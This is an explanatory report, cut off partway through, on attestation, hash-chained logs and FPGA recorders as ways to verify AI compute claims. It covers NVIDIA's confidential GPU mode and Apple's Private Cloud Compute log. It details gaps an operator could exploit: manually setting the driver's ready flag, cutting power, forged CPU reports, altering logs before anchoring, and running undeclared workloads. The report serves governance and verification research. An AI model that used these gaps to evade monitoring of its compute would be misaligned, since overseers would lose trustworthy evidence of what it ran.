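# Hardware attestation and FPGA-anchored audit logs for AI compute: what trust they provide and what they assume

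## What attestation and tamper-evident logs are

Hardware attestation is a procedure in which a chip signs a statement about the software and firmware a machine has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check it. A tamper-evident log is a list of records built so that any later change can be detected. The two are often used together. The log gives an account of what a machine did, and attestation gives an outsider some reason to believe that the expected software wrote the log.

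These tools would serve the difficult purpose of checking claims about AI compute. A company or state that runs thousands of AI chips (the prover) makes claims about what it trained on them and how much computing it used. A regulator, an auditor or a rival state (the verifier) wants to check those claims without taking the prover's word and, usually, without seeing the model. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for an outside auditor of each signatory's safety controls but does not set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies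 have since agreed to hire that auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, gives 64 hexadecimal digits. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, or to recover an unknown input from its output except by guessing. So anyone who has the 64 digits for a file can later check whether another file is identical to it, but can't tell from the digits whether the contents are any good.

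This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a published hash that fixes data without revealing it. A developer could publish the hash of a training record today, keep the record secret, and hand it to an auditor next year, who would hash it again and compare. (If the data is easy to guess, a yes or a no for instance, anyone can hash both answers and see which one fits. The usual remedy is to hash the data together with a long random number, which the developer also keeps secret until the audit.)

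A digital signature uses two keys. The holder of the private key signs a message with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows only that something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that when an AI system keeps signed records of its own actions, an operator can secretly swap in a different model or switch off a safety filter, and the records can still be well formed and correctly signed because the altered software holds the same key.

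A public key is a number, so the verifier needs a reason to connect it with a particular chip. A certificate is a statement, signed with someone else's key, that the public key belongs to that chip. Certificates form a chain in which the chip maker's root key signs a certificate for a factory key, and the factory key signs one for the chip's key. The verifier, which already has the root key, checks each signature in the chain and trusts the chip's key only as much as it trusts the chip maker.

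Attestation and tamper-evident logs rely on cryptography that is supposed to be unbreakable. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and reported that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. They did not name the weakened algorithms. If signature schemes used in attestation hardware are among them, replacing keys fixed in silicon at the factory will take much longer than updating a website.

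### One attestation, from power-on to verdict

The common vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, illustrates it with a machine that starts in three stages: a small program in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader, and an operating system kernel.

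When the power comes on, the processor runs the ROM program, which hashes the bootloader's code before handing over control. A hash taken before the code runs is called a measurement. The bootloader then measures the kernel and starts it, and the kernel can go on to measure an application or a file of model weights. Nothing checks the ROM program, which makes it the root of trust. The verifier has to take the manufacturer's word that it behaves correctly.

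The measurements need a safe place. If a malicious bootloader could rewrite the measurement of itself, it would put the innocent value there. So the machine keeps them in a register that software cannot set, only extend. On many servers this register sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small separate security chip. The rule for extending it is

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. At a reset the register goes back to a known starting value, often all zeros.

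A simplified register shows why this works. Instead of hashing, it multiplies its old value by 3, adds the new measurement, and keeps the last two digits. If it starts at 0 and the measurements are 41, 17 and 58, its value goes to 41, then 40, then 78. If someone tampers with the bootloader and its measurement changes from 41 to 42, the register ends at 87. If the original first two components load in the opposite order, it ends at 34. In this simplified version, the malicious bootloader could hide the change by submitting 49 instead of 58 as the last measurement, which would bring the register back to 78. With a real hash function, nobody knows how to find such a value.

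The register holds only one final value for the whole sequence, so the machine also keeps a list of the individual measurements. The verifier applies the extension rule to each entry in order and checks whether the result matches the register's value. The list needs no protection, because a false list would produce a value that doesn't match.

A TPM relies on another component to supply its measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. If the ROM program has a flaw and passes along the expected hash while starting different code, the register still ends at the expected value, and every later step of the attestation succeeds. This weakness recurs in several of the failures of real systems.

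The verifier requests proof by sending the machine a nonce, which is a fresh random number. The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce, using an attestation key that never leaves the hardware, and returns the result. For a TPM, this signed result is called a quote. Without the nonce, an operator could save a quote from when the machine was clean and reuse it indefinitely.

The nonce shows only that the chip signed after the verifier picked the number. The signed measurements may date from a boot three months earlier, and the machine's state may change a moment after the signature. A signed timestamp can replace the nonce, but it needs a trustworthy clock, which many trusted execution environments (parts of a processor that isolate and encrypt a program's memory, even from the machine's operator) lack. Alternatively, a central service can send every machine and every verifier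 the same periodically changing identifier. The verifier then doesn't have to track a nonce for each machine, which helps when there are thousands, but the service is one more party to trust.

On receiving the quote, the verifier does four things:

- follows the certificate chain from the chip maker's root key to the attestation key;
- checks the signature;
- compares the nonce with the one it sent;
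- compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it expects to see.

The reference values come from whoever vouches for the software. A match shows that the machine loaded the bytes the publisher intended, including any bugs. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, acknowledges that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit of the code. If no independent person has read the program, a customer learns very little about it from a matching hash.

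In the RATS vocabulary, the attester is the machine that produces the signed evidence, the verifier is the party that appraises it, and the relying party is the party that acts on the verdict. A bank's server that refuses to transact with an unhealthy machine is a relying party. Under an AI agreement, an inspectorate might be the verifier and the member governments the relying parties. The architecture lets one organization hold several roles, but some combinations defeat the purpose of attestation. If the company that operates the machines also runs the verifier, outsiders still have to take the company's word. The relying party also has to act on the verdict. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a verifier has no effect on security if it only files attestations where nobody looks at them.

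Sokolov tested the whole exchange on a small scale, using a software emulation of a TPM in which one register stood for the identity of an AI model. The quote included the nonce and the hash of a record of an AI agent's action, so a single signature covered both the record and the state of the machine. The quote passed when the state was correct and the nonce was fresh. When Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched its reference value. An old quote sent in answer to a new nonce failed the freshness check, and a forged record presented with a genuine quote also failed. The protocol therefore worked as intended in emulation. Sokolov stresses that the test is not evidence about real hardware, because the TPM was a program, the record was invented, and the "model" was a stand-in hash not computed from actual weights.

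### A log with four entries

Suppose a data center records its jobs:

- e1: 08:00, job 17 starts on 512 chips
- e2: 11:00, job 17 stops
- e3: 11:05, job 18 starts on 4,096 chips
- e4: 19:00, job 18 stops

A hash chain links each entry to everything before it. From a fixed starting value h0, the recorder computes h1 = H(h0 ‖ e1), then h2 = H(h1 ‖ e2), and so on to h4. The register in the TPM follows the same rule and is in effect a hash chain that keeps only its latest value.

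A Merkle tree combines the entries in pairs instead. The recorder hashes each entry to get L1 to L4, hashes those in pairs to get N12 and N34, and hashes N12 and N34 together to get a single value, the root. Suppose the operator then changes e3 to show that job 18 used 512 chips.

| Value | Inputs | Does it change with e3? |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | h0, e1 | no |
| h2 | h1, e2 | no |
| h3 | h2, e3 | yes |
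| h4 | h3, e4 | yes |
| L1, L2, L4 | e1, e2, e4 | no |
| L3 | e3 | yes |
| N12 | L1, L2 | no |
| N34 | L3, L4 | yes |
| root | N12, N34 | yes |

In both structures the last value changes, so a verifier who holds the original h4 or root will notice. The structures differ in how much data the verifier needs to check one entry. To check e3 against h4, it needs h2, e3 and every later entry. To check e3 against the root, it needs only e3, L4 and N12, from which it can compute the other hashes. For a log of about a million entries, the tree requires 20 hashes like L4 and N12, while the chain can require hundreds of thousands of entries. The tree also lets the prover show one entry without revealing the contents of the others. Transparency logs, such as Apple's public list of software permitted on its Private Cloud Compute servers, use trees for reasons like these.

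A verifier can detect an operator's edits only if someone other than the operator holds the latest hash. An operator who edits e3 before anyone outside has a copy of h4 can compute a new h3 and h4, and the edited log will be consistent. Anchoring addresses this by storing the latest hash in separate hardware that the monitored machine cannot rewrite, or by sending it to the verifier every few minutes. If the hash is sent periodically, the operator can still edit entries added since the last transmission without being detected.

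### Unaltered, true and complete

Hashing can show that nobody has altered a record since a commitment to it reached someone else. It doesn't establish whether the record was true when written or whether it is complete. People who hear that a log is "cryptographically secured" tend to assume more protection than hashing provides.

Whether an entry is true depends on what recorded it and what data was available to that recorder. If the recorder in the data center logs 512 chips for a job that ran on 4,096, the chain preserves the false number as well as it would the true one. Attestation helps somewhat because it can show that the software both sides agreed on wrote the entry, but that software may only be copying a figure from the operator's scheduling system. Sokolov compares an ordinary signed log to a logbook that the crew writes, and the desired log to an aircraft's flight recorder, which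 a manufacturer other than the airline builds and seals and an independent investigator opens. By that comparison, the recorder's credibility depends mostly on who built it and who has custody of it, and cryptography can't provide an independent builder or custodian.

Completeness is the hardest of the three properties to establish. Numbering the entries exposes a gap in the middle, and a verifier who holds h4 will notice if the operator later presents a log that stops at e2. Neither measure detects a job that never produced an entry, or a building full of chips that nobody connected to the recorder.

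*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, organizes its plan for checking AI treaties around the same gap. It divides the task into checking that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and establishing that there are no undeclared uses. The second part requires accounting for all the work done in known data centers and ruling out hidden ones. Attestation and logs mainly help with the first part. For the second, the paper relies on other means, including power meters whose readings the declared work must add up to, staff interviews, whistleblower programs and espionage. Baker and colleagues are optimistic that several such layers could eventually each verify compliance on their own. However, they expect the hardware-based layers to be circumventable until research has made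 substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet.

A verifier will also find that some records are missing. An attestation can fail because of a faulty cable, and the Trusted Computing Group worries about such failures because hardware worth millions can be condemned over one wrong signal. An operator with something to hide would therefore have a ready excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, where inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. This works against an outright refusal but less well against a steady rate of plausible breakdowns, so the equipment's reliability becomes part of its security.

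### What an FPGA is

If the recorder is separate hardware, its designer must choose what type of chip to use. An ordinary processor has fixed circuits that carry out instructions from memory, so its owner or an intruder can change its behavior by loading different software. A fixed-function chip has one task built into its circuits at the factory. It is fast and efficient, and nobody can reprogram its circuits, but it is expensive to design, and correcting a mistake means making new chips.

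A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) lies between the two. It is manufactured as a grid of small logic elements with switchable wiring between them. A typical element is a lookup table. A table with four inputs stores 16 bits, one output for each combination of inputs, so it can implement any logic function of four inputs. A file called the bitstream fills in all the tables and sets all the switches. The chip then behaves as a circuit, with data flowing through many elements at once. For example, it can hash network traffic as the traffic passes, without an operating system. The same design takes more silicon and power on an FPGA than on a fixed-function chip, and usually runs slower.

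An FPGA suits a recorder for two reasons. Its logic can be small enough for people from both sides to read in full, which shrinks the trusted computing base (everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold). The manufacturer also does not know which circuit will go where on the chip, which makes it harder to plant a flaw in the part that matters. The weakness is the bitstream, which many FPGAs load from a separate memory chip at every start. Anyone who can replace the bitstream can change what the recorder does, which is roughly how researchers defeated Cisco's Trust Anchor and Xilinx's encrypted bitstreams.

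### Four adversaries

Whether an attestation or log is trustworthy depends on who is trying to defeat it. Four kinds of adversary matter for AI compute.

The remote software attacker reaches the machine only over a network. Commercial attestation handles this attacker fairly well, because any change to the boot software changes the measurements at the next start. It does not detect a break-in that exploits a bug in a running program, because the machine measured that program before it ran and the register still holds the old, correct measurement.

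An operator with administrator rights decides what the machine boots, controls its network connection and often its clock, and can switch it off to avoid giving an unfavorable answer. In AI verification, this operator is the prover, so the verifier has to plan for a hostile operator even when relations are friendly. Trusted execution environments are designed to keep such an operator out of a program's memory, but the Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that a malicious host can still infer or influence what happens inside one through subtle leakage.

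An operator with physical access can also open the case, attach instruments to the wiring, swap components, and take months over it. Birkholz and colleagues note that verifiers often trust a device on their own premises but not the same model in someone else's hands, because possession makes a number of attacks possible. For such settings, they list specialized hardware that withstands attempts to open the chip's package, disturb its power supply or clock, or read secrets from its power draw. Data center chips spend their whole working lives in the prover's building, with the prover's technicians.

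The last adversary is the chip designer or manufacturer, which can build in a hidden flaw or keep a copy of the keys. If the factory generates attestation keys outside the chip and copies them in, anyone who sees a key in transit can forge attestations in that chip's name. Generating the key inside the chip removes this danger, but the factory could still certify an attacker's public key as the chip's. The certificate chain gives no protection against a dishonest manufacturer, because every signature in it would be genuine. These adversaries can also work together. Cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, which makes the operator and the manufacturer the same company, and Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that an opaque hash gives no meaningful assurance if a state compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised software. Rival states face this problem from the start, because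 at least one of them will rely on chips it neither designed nor made.

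## NVIDIA's data center GPUs: proving what a machine was running

Large AI models mostly train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. NVIDIA is the largest maker of GPUs. Its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) introduced a mode called confidential computing, which the later Blackwell GPUs (including the B200 and B300) also have. In this mode, the GPU joins a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, the CPU, and can sign a report on its identity and firmware.

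NVIDIA built its confidential computing mode for customers who rent a GPU in someone else's data center and don't want the operator to see their data. The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), gives the goals as keeping the host from reading or altering the customer's code and data, and stopping basic physical attacks such as a probe on the wiring between CPU and GPU. Such a customer checks the attestation for its own protection and gains nothing by cheating. Under an AI agreement, the prover is in the customer's position and may have strong reasons to cheat, and the verifier is an outside party that NVIDIA didn't design the mode to serve.

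### From the fused key to the first calculation

Each GPU has a private signing key fused into its silicon at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host machine never have access to this key. That claim covers only the chip in use, so the verifier still has to trust NVIDIA that nobody kept a copy of the key at the factory.

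When the GPU powers on, it checks that NVIDIA signed each piece of firmware before running it. The hardware then blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

The server also needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which can run a confidential virtual machine. The CPU isolates and encrypts this machine's memory so that the host's software can't read it. The host assigns the GPU to the virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, then opens a session with the GPU's firmware using a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives both sides a shared secret key that an eavesdropper can't derive from their messages.

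From then on, the two sides encrypt what they send each other. The GPU has no direct access to the virtual machine's protected memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory. The GPU then reads, decrypts and checks the data. The host can read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. Each message has an authentication tag that exposes any alteration, and both sides count messages, so an old message that is resent fails to decrypt.

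Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt data directly on the link and skip the buffer, if the CPU and the system software support it. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential AI services, was still waiting for the Linux kernel to add that support in June 2026.

The driver accepts no work until a "ready" flag is set on the GPU. Normally NVIDIA's attestation software sets the flag after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand, according to the driver's release notes (NVIDIA, 2025). This is harmless when the user is the party at risk. But a prover who wants to skip the check can also set the flag, so a verifier can't infer from a working GPU that it was attested.

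### Why the verifier needs two reports

To attest the GPU, the verifier sends a nonce and gets back a signed report with measurements. NVIDIA's tools turn the result into a list of claims, and the current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has 31 of them in its detailed set. They include:

- the GPU's hardware model and unique identity;
- the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board;
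- whether the measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, and whether the nonce matches;
- whether secure boot is on and the debugging facilities are off;
- whether the certificates are valid, expired or revoked.

In the NVIDIA support forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes compiling and loading a modified version of NVIDIA's driver and being surprised that the attestation still passed. The reply explains that the GPU measures only what runs on the GPU, and that the "driver" measurements in that list come from some firmware the driver delivers to it at startup. The driver itself runs on the CPU, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check it directly.

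This gap matters because the driver holds one end of the encrypted session, and a doctored driver could copy everything that passes through. So the verifier needs a second report, from the CPU, containing a measurement of the virtual machine, including the driver. NVIDIA describes a joint check in which its remote attestation service receives both reports as one bundle. Once the bundle passes, the model's owner can release the decryption key for the weights to that virtual machine.

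Both reports also have to come from the same computer. TEE.fail defeated this requirement by combining forged CPU reports with GPU reports from another machine. The CPU report also depends on Intel's or AMD's firmware, and AMD's has had a separate serious flaw.

| Question | GPU's report | CPU's report |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine NVIDIA GPU? | yes | no |
| Which firmware did the GPU load, and is debugging off? | yes | no |
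| Which driver and operating system started? | no | yes, if the measurement covers them |
| Which AI model did the machine load? | no | only if measured software hashes the weights and adds the result |
| Was it training or inference, and on what data? | no | only if measured software records it |
| What happened after startup? | no | only if measured software records it |
| What were the other machines in the building doing? | no | no |

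### What a passing machine may be doing

None of the 31 claims concerns a model, a dataset or a type of workload. The omission is deliberate, because a GPU is a general-purpose machine and a cloud customer already knows what it is running. But it leaves the verifier in an AI agreement with very little evidence of what a server was used for. A company could declare that a server answers customers' questions with a released model while using it to train a successor. A valid pair of reports would look the same in either case, provided the virtual machine started from the same image and fetched its instructions afterwards.

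Releasing a decryption key only to an attested machine assures the model's owner that the weights can't run on a machine that failed the check. It doesn't show that the attested machine ran nothing else. And if the prover owns the weights, it also holds the key and can release it to any machine.

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, although its release notes recommend repeating it regularly. Hourly attestation would detect a reboot into different firmware, but it would not give the verifier any more information about the work done between checks.

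H100 GPUs already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic on their links. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, discusses adapting them to measure how much computing a chip has done. But according to the white paper, confidential mode switches the performance counters off because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing, which is much the same inference a regulator would want to make. A developer mode leaves them on, but NVIDIA notes that a GPU started in that mode fails attestation. On current products, then, a verifier can have either a passing attestation or readings from the performance counters, and getting both would require a new design.

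NVIDIA's threat model also excludes some threats that matter more in verification than in the cloud. Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service out of scope. If a host cuts the power, a cloud customer loses some time but its data stays safe. In verification, a prover could cut the power to keep the verifier from getting an answer it doesn't want to give.

### What it costs in speed

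NVIDIA's headline figure for performance with confidential computing on is 98% of normal. It comes from a test published in July 2026, which ran the model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 8-bit precision on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX, using the serving program SGLang. The engineers compared performance with confidential computing on and off, using 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and two prompt sizes.

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput change, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput change, 8,192-token prompts |
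|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| 8 | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| 16 | −5.3% | −2.8% |
| 32 | −6.3% | −1.0% |
| 64 | −6.2% | −2.3% |
| 128 | −7.5% | −3.5% |
| 256 | −4.6% | −3.6% |

Only two of the 14 configurations reached 98%, and the lowest result was 92.5%. These losses are still small, and on their own would hardly be a reason to refuse attestation for a service like this one. But the test is the vendor's own, and it covers only inference on one model.

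The performance loss comes mostly from communication between the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA attributes it to the extra time needed to submit each piece of work securely, which matters most when the pieces are small, and to the lower speed of encrypted transfers. *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), from another vendor, Phala, supports this explanation. On a B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of their normal speed in confidential mode, but serving a model lost throughput because transfers to and from the GPU had to run one at a time. Overhead therefore depends on how often a workload communicates between the CPU and GPU, and a percentage measured on one workload is a poor predictor of the overhead on another.

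### From one GPU to eight, and then to thousands

The first confidential mode gave one GPU to one virtual machine, and a single GPU is too small for a large model. For Hopper, NVIDIA added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them. According to NVIDIA's announcement of its general availability, attestation in this mode also measures the switches. The GPUs exchange data unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, so someone with physical access and the right instruments could in principle read it.

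Blackwell closes that gap with encryption hardware on the NVLink connections, though the software came later than the chips. In August 2025 the white paper described encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still allowed only one B200 per virtual machine. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, which package AI software to run in this mode, listed multi-GPU support for the B200. The notes require every GPU on the server to be in confidential mode and, in a multi-GPU setup, to be assigned to the same virtual machine.

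Eight GPUs are enough to serve many models, but a frontier training run uses far more. A job on 4,096 GPUs would need 512 such virtual machines, each with its own pair of reports. It would also need a trustworthy way to show that all 512 were working on one job and that no others had joined in, and the GPU's claims have no field for that.

Confidential mode also complicates traffic between servers. Large clusters generally rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data between a GPU and the network without routing it through the CPU's memory, but the August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, enlarges the protected unit to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with encryption on every connection, according to *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security* (2026). The same job would then take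 57 racks, which would make the bookkeeping easier, but someone would still have to write software to do it.

### Attaching a record to the report

If the hardware can't attest to the workload, software has to record it, and the hardware can attest to that software. Usually, both sides agree on a recording program, which starts inside the confidential virtual machine so that the CPU's report covers it. The program then puts a hash of its records into a field of that report that the CPU signs without interpreting. Sokolov notes that this technique is old and that Intel's earlier SGX enclaves had a field for it. The nonce is the only value in NVIDIA's list of GPU claims that the requester chooses, so the CPU's report is the natural place to attach a record.

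The simplest useful record is a hash of the model's weights. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose computing that hash on the GPU rather than on the CPU, as is usual. They estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the CPU takes several minutes. They also object that someone with access to the GPU's memory or its link to the CPU could change the weights after the CPU checks them and before the GPU uses them.

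Spoczynski and Melara's framework cuts the weights into chunks, hashes many chunks in parallel, and combines the results in a Merkle tree whose root the program compares with the expected value. If a model is too big for the GPU's memory, the program processes it one chunk at a time. After fine-tuning, the program needs to rehash only the parts that changed. Spoczynski and Melara wrote the hashing code for Intel's GPUs and connected it to PyTorch, a common library for AI models.

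The results are much less developed than the design. Spoczynski and Melara claim that checking a 100-gigabyte model now takes seconds instead of minutes, but they give no measurements for this, and the figures they do give don't fit together well. They estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each takes 50 to 100 hours of CPU time. That is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes, well under "several minutes". They also give a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but they say the link that brings the weights to the GPU moves 32 gigabytes a second, so a gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds just to arrive.

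The sample PyTorch loader also leaves a time gap between checking the model and loading it. It reads the file and hashes it on the GPU, then opens the file again to load the model into the CPU's memory, so the bytes it loads may differ from the bytes it checked. A production version could fix this by loading the same copy it hashed.

More important for a verifier, the attestation is still only planned. A table of capabilities lists GPU hashing as working on current hardware, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future features that depend on TDX Connect, Intel's scheme for extending a confidential virtual machine to an attached device. For now, a verifier would still have to trust whoever runs the hashing program.

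EQTY Lab, which makes tools for tracing how AI systems were created, sells a product called Verifiable Compute. The company says it produces signed records of AI work that are tied to the trusted hardware of the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's overhead figures for confidential mode don't include the extra work of keeping such records.

Sokolov's scheme for AI agents attaches a different kind of record, covering what the agent did, who authorized it and what resulted. It gives every action a two-part verdict, one part on the authorization and one on the platform. The scheme is meant to catch properly authorized actions on a machine that fails attestation. The test described earlier used an emulated TPM and no GPU, and the program acting as the verifier did not check the certificate chain. Sokolov's proposed next study would use real hardware and a real model measurement.

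Even on real hardware, the signed record would show only that someone bound this output to this machine in this state, not that the model produced the output. A verifier who reruns the model on the recorded input will often get a different answer, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Sokolov explains that to make checking by rerun possible, the record would also need to include the settings and the state of the random number generator. The rerun would need to use the same numerical software, because parallel arithmetic can give slightly different results depending on the order of the additions.

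Training is even harder to verify, because the weights change at every step and a hash of the finished model doesn't show how it was trained. Researchers have proposed saving snapshots of the weights during training and recording which data came next, so that a verifier could rerun a few segments and compare the results. Ansari lists these methods, too, among those that still require research.

### Whose services the verifier needs

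Every check of a GPU's report leads back to NVIDIA. The company certifies the GPUs' keys, and it also runs three services:

- The reference value service hosts the measurements that a verifier should expect, signed by NVIDIA. Anyone can query it, as a wiki page of the IETF shows.
- The remote attestation service compares a GPU's report with those values and returns a signed verdict. NVIDIA runs it inside an attested environment of its own.
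- The revocation service, in the description of NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, reports whether the certificate behind a set of reference values is still good.

A verifier can do the comparison itself instead of using the remote attestation service, but this removes only part of its dependence on NVIDIA. Intel offers a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs and acknowledges that it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A verifier could store copies of the reference values, but stored revocation data would miss any key compromised after the copy was made. To check the CPU's half of the evidence, the verifier also needs certificates from Intel or AMD.

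With each check, NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and the identity of the individual GPU, according to its privacy notice. A company may not mind, but a government whose inspectors check its rival's chips might, and so might the rival, since a US company could see which GPUs the inspectors checked and when.

Even a perfect match has limited meaning, because outsiders can't read most of what they are matching, and for the most part only NVIDIA knows what the firmware does. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an outside analysis of Hopper, cites proprietary components and a lack of public specifications as obstacles, and reconstructs the system from scattered sources.

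### Why governance use still needs research

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. He rates attesting a workload with trusted execution environments on AI chips, to the standard a regulator or treaty would need, as requiring research and development. This attestation would be used to prove that a safety test ran and gave a certain result, that training avoided a forbidden dataset, or that a run stayed under a compute limit. Ansari gives a split rating to a related mechanism, in which a regulator periodically renews a chip's license to operate. Building it on today's commercial attestation is near-term, but making it resist a state with physical access to the chip requires research and development.

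Ansari gives several reasons. Trusted execution environments leak information through their power draw and timing. Intel's SGX enclaves have been broken repeatedly. Cryptography built into hardware is hard to replace once an algorithm weakens. Ansari's central reason is scale, because confidential computing on GPUs "do[es] not yet support multi-GPU workloads".

That last statement was already out of date when the review appeared in April 2026. Ansari took it from an earlier proposal, and NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for Hopper was available by August 2025. The argument still holds, because Ansari's comparison is with training runs on hundreds or thousands of chips, and NVIDIA has not documented a way to attest a whole run of that size. The ratings come from a reading of the literature and take the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. They summarize the published work reasonably well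 but can't replace testing.

Ansari proposes a standard of tamper evidence rather than unbreakable hardware. As in nuclear inspections, the aim is for an inspector to notice interference afterwards. The threat model for NVIDIA's current GPUs excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so seals, cameras and inspectors would have to provide most of the tamper evidence.

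## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a public log of permitted software

A matching hash provides little assurance if nobody independent has examined the software behind it, and outsiders have little chance to examine NVIDIA's firmware. Apple tries to let outsiders examine the software that runs Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the cloud service behind the more demanding AI features of iPhones, iPads and Macs. It records the measurement of every release in a public transparency log and publishes the software too. Apple devices send data only to PCC servers that attest to running a logged release.

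Private Cloud Compute (PCC) resembles the AI verification problem more closely than a rented GPU does, because Apple is the prover. In its 2024 design description, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that a server will use a request only to answer it, keep nothing afterwards, and never let Apple's staff see the data. End-to-end encryption can't guarantee this, because a language model has to process the prompt unencrypted to answer it.

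### One request, from phone to server

When someone asks an iPhone to summarize an email, software on the phone decides whether the phone's own model can do the job. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that requests for summaries go to PCC (*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026). The phone doesn't show the user where a request is processed, and it has no setting to keep all processing local.

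The phone first has to show, without revealing whose it is, that it may use the service. Apple's identity service gives it an eligibility token with a blind signature, which is a signature on a value the signer can't see. Apple can later verify the signature but can't tell which phone received the token. The phone exchanges the token for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

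A load balancer then offers the phone a small set of servers that are likely to be free. Each server has an attestation tied to keys in its Secure Enclave, a protected part of the Apple chip. The phone checks that Apple has certified the server's key and that the server's measurement appears in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass these checks can decrypt it. The relay and the load balancer handle the ciphertext but don't have a key to decrypt it.

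The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. The Secure Enclave generates a new random key for the server's storage at every reboot and discards the old one, which makes anything left there unreadable.

The phone's anonymity also limits the damage from a physical attack. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might break into a few servers. Because requests reach the load balancer without the user's identity, the attacker can't steer one person's requests to a compromised server. Each server can also decrypt only a small share of all requests.

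### How the log stops a secret build

Suppose Apple, or a government with power over Apple, wants to copy one person's requests. Copying them requires a special build of the server software, which has its own measurement. If Apple leaves that measurement out of the log, the person's phone won't encrypt anything to the server. If Apple adds it, everyone can see the entry, and Apple can't remove it later without detection.

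Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, which covers a similar log for the software on Google's phones, describes the two proofs that make this work. An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a given entry, as the hashes L4 and N12 did for e3 in the data center's log. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one. In a simple tree, suppose the first four releases have the root R, and the operator adds four more releases whose hashes combine to S. The new root is

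H(R ‖ S)

Anyone who kept R needs only S to recompute the new root. If the operator had altered one of the first four releases, the root computed from R and S would not match the operator's new root.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the target and the other to everyone else. *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) explains that the usual protection is a witness, an independent party that checks that each new version of the log extends the last. If phones require a witness's signature, the operator can't show one phone a separate version. Otherwise, someone has to compare what different phones saw. Users can review the log on their own devices, according to Dittmar and colleagues, but few are likely to compare what they see with other users.

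Apple promises to publish each new release within 90 days of logging it, or when related software updates come out, if that is sooner. A release can therefore handle requests for up to three months before researchers can inspect it. The logged hash commits Apple to the exact bytes in the meantime, so a malicious release would leave evidence, but researchers might not find it until long after the release had copied someone's data.

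### Two servers that pass the same checks

A log entry shows that Apple approved a release, but not that anyone has read the code or that the code does what Apple promised. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) illustrates this with Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw pixels to PCC, which turns them into a finished JPEG, so the server needs access to the picture.

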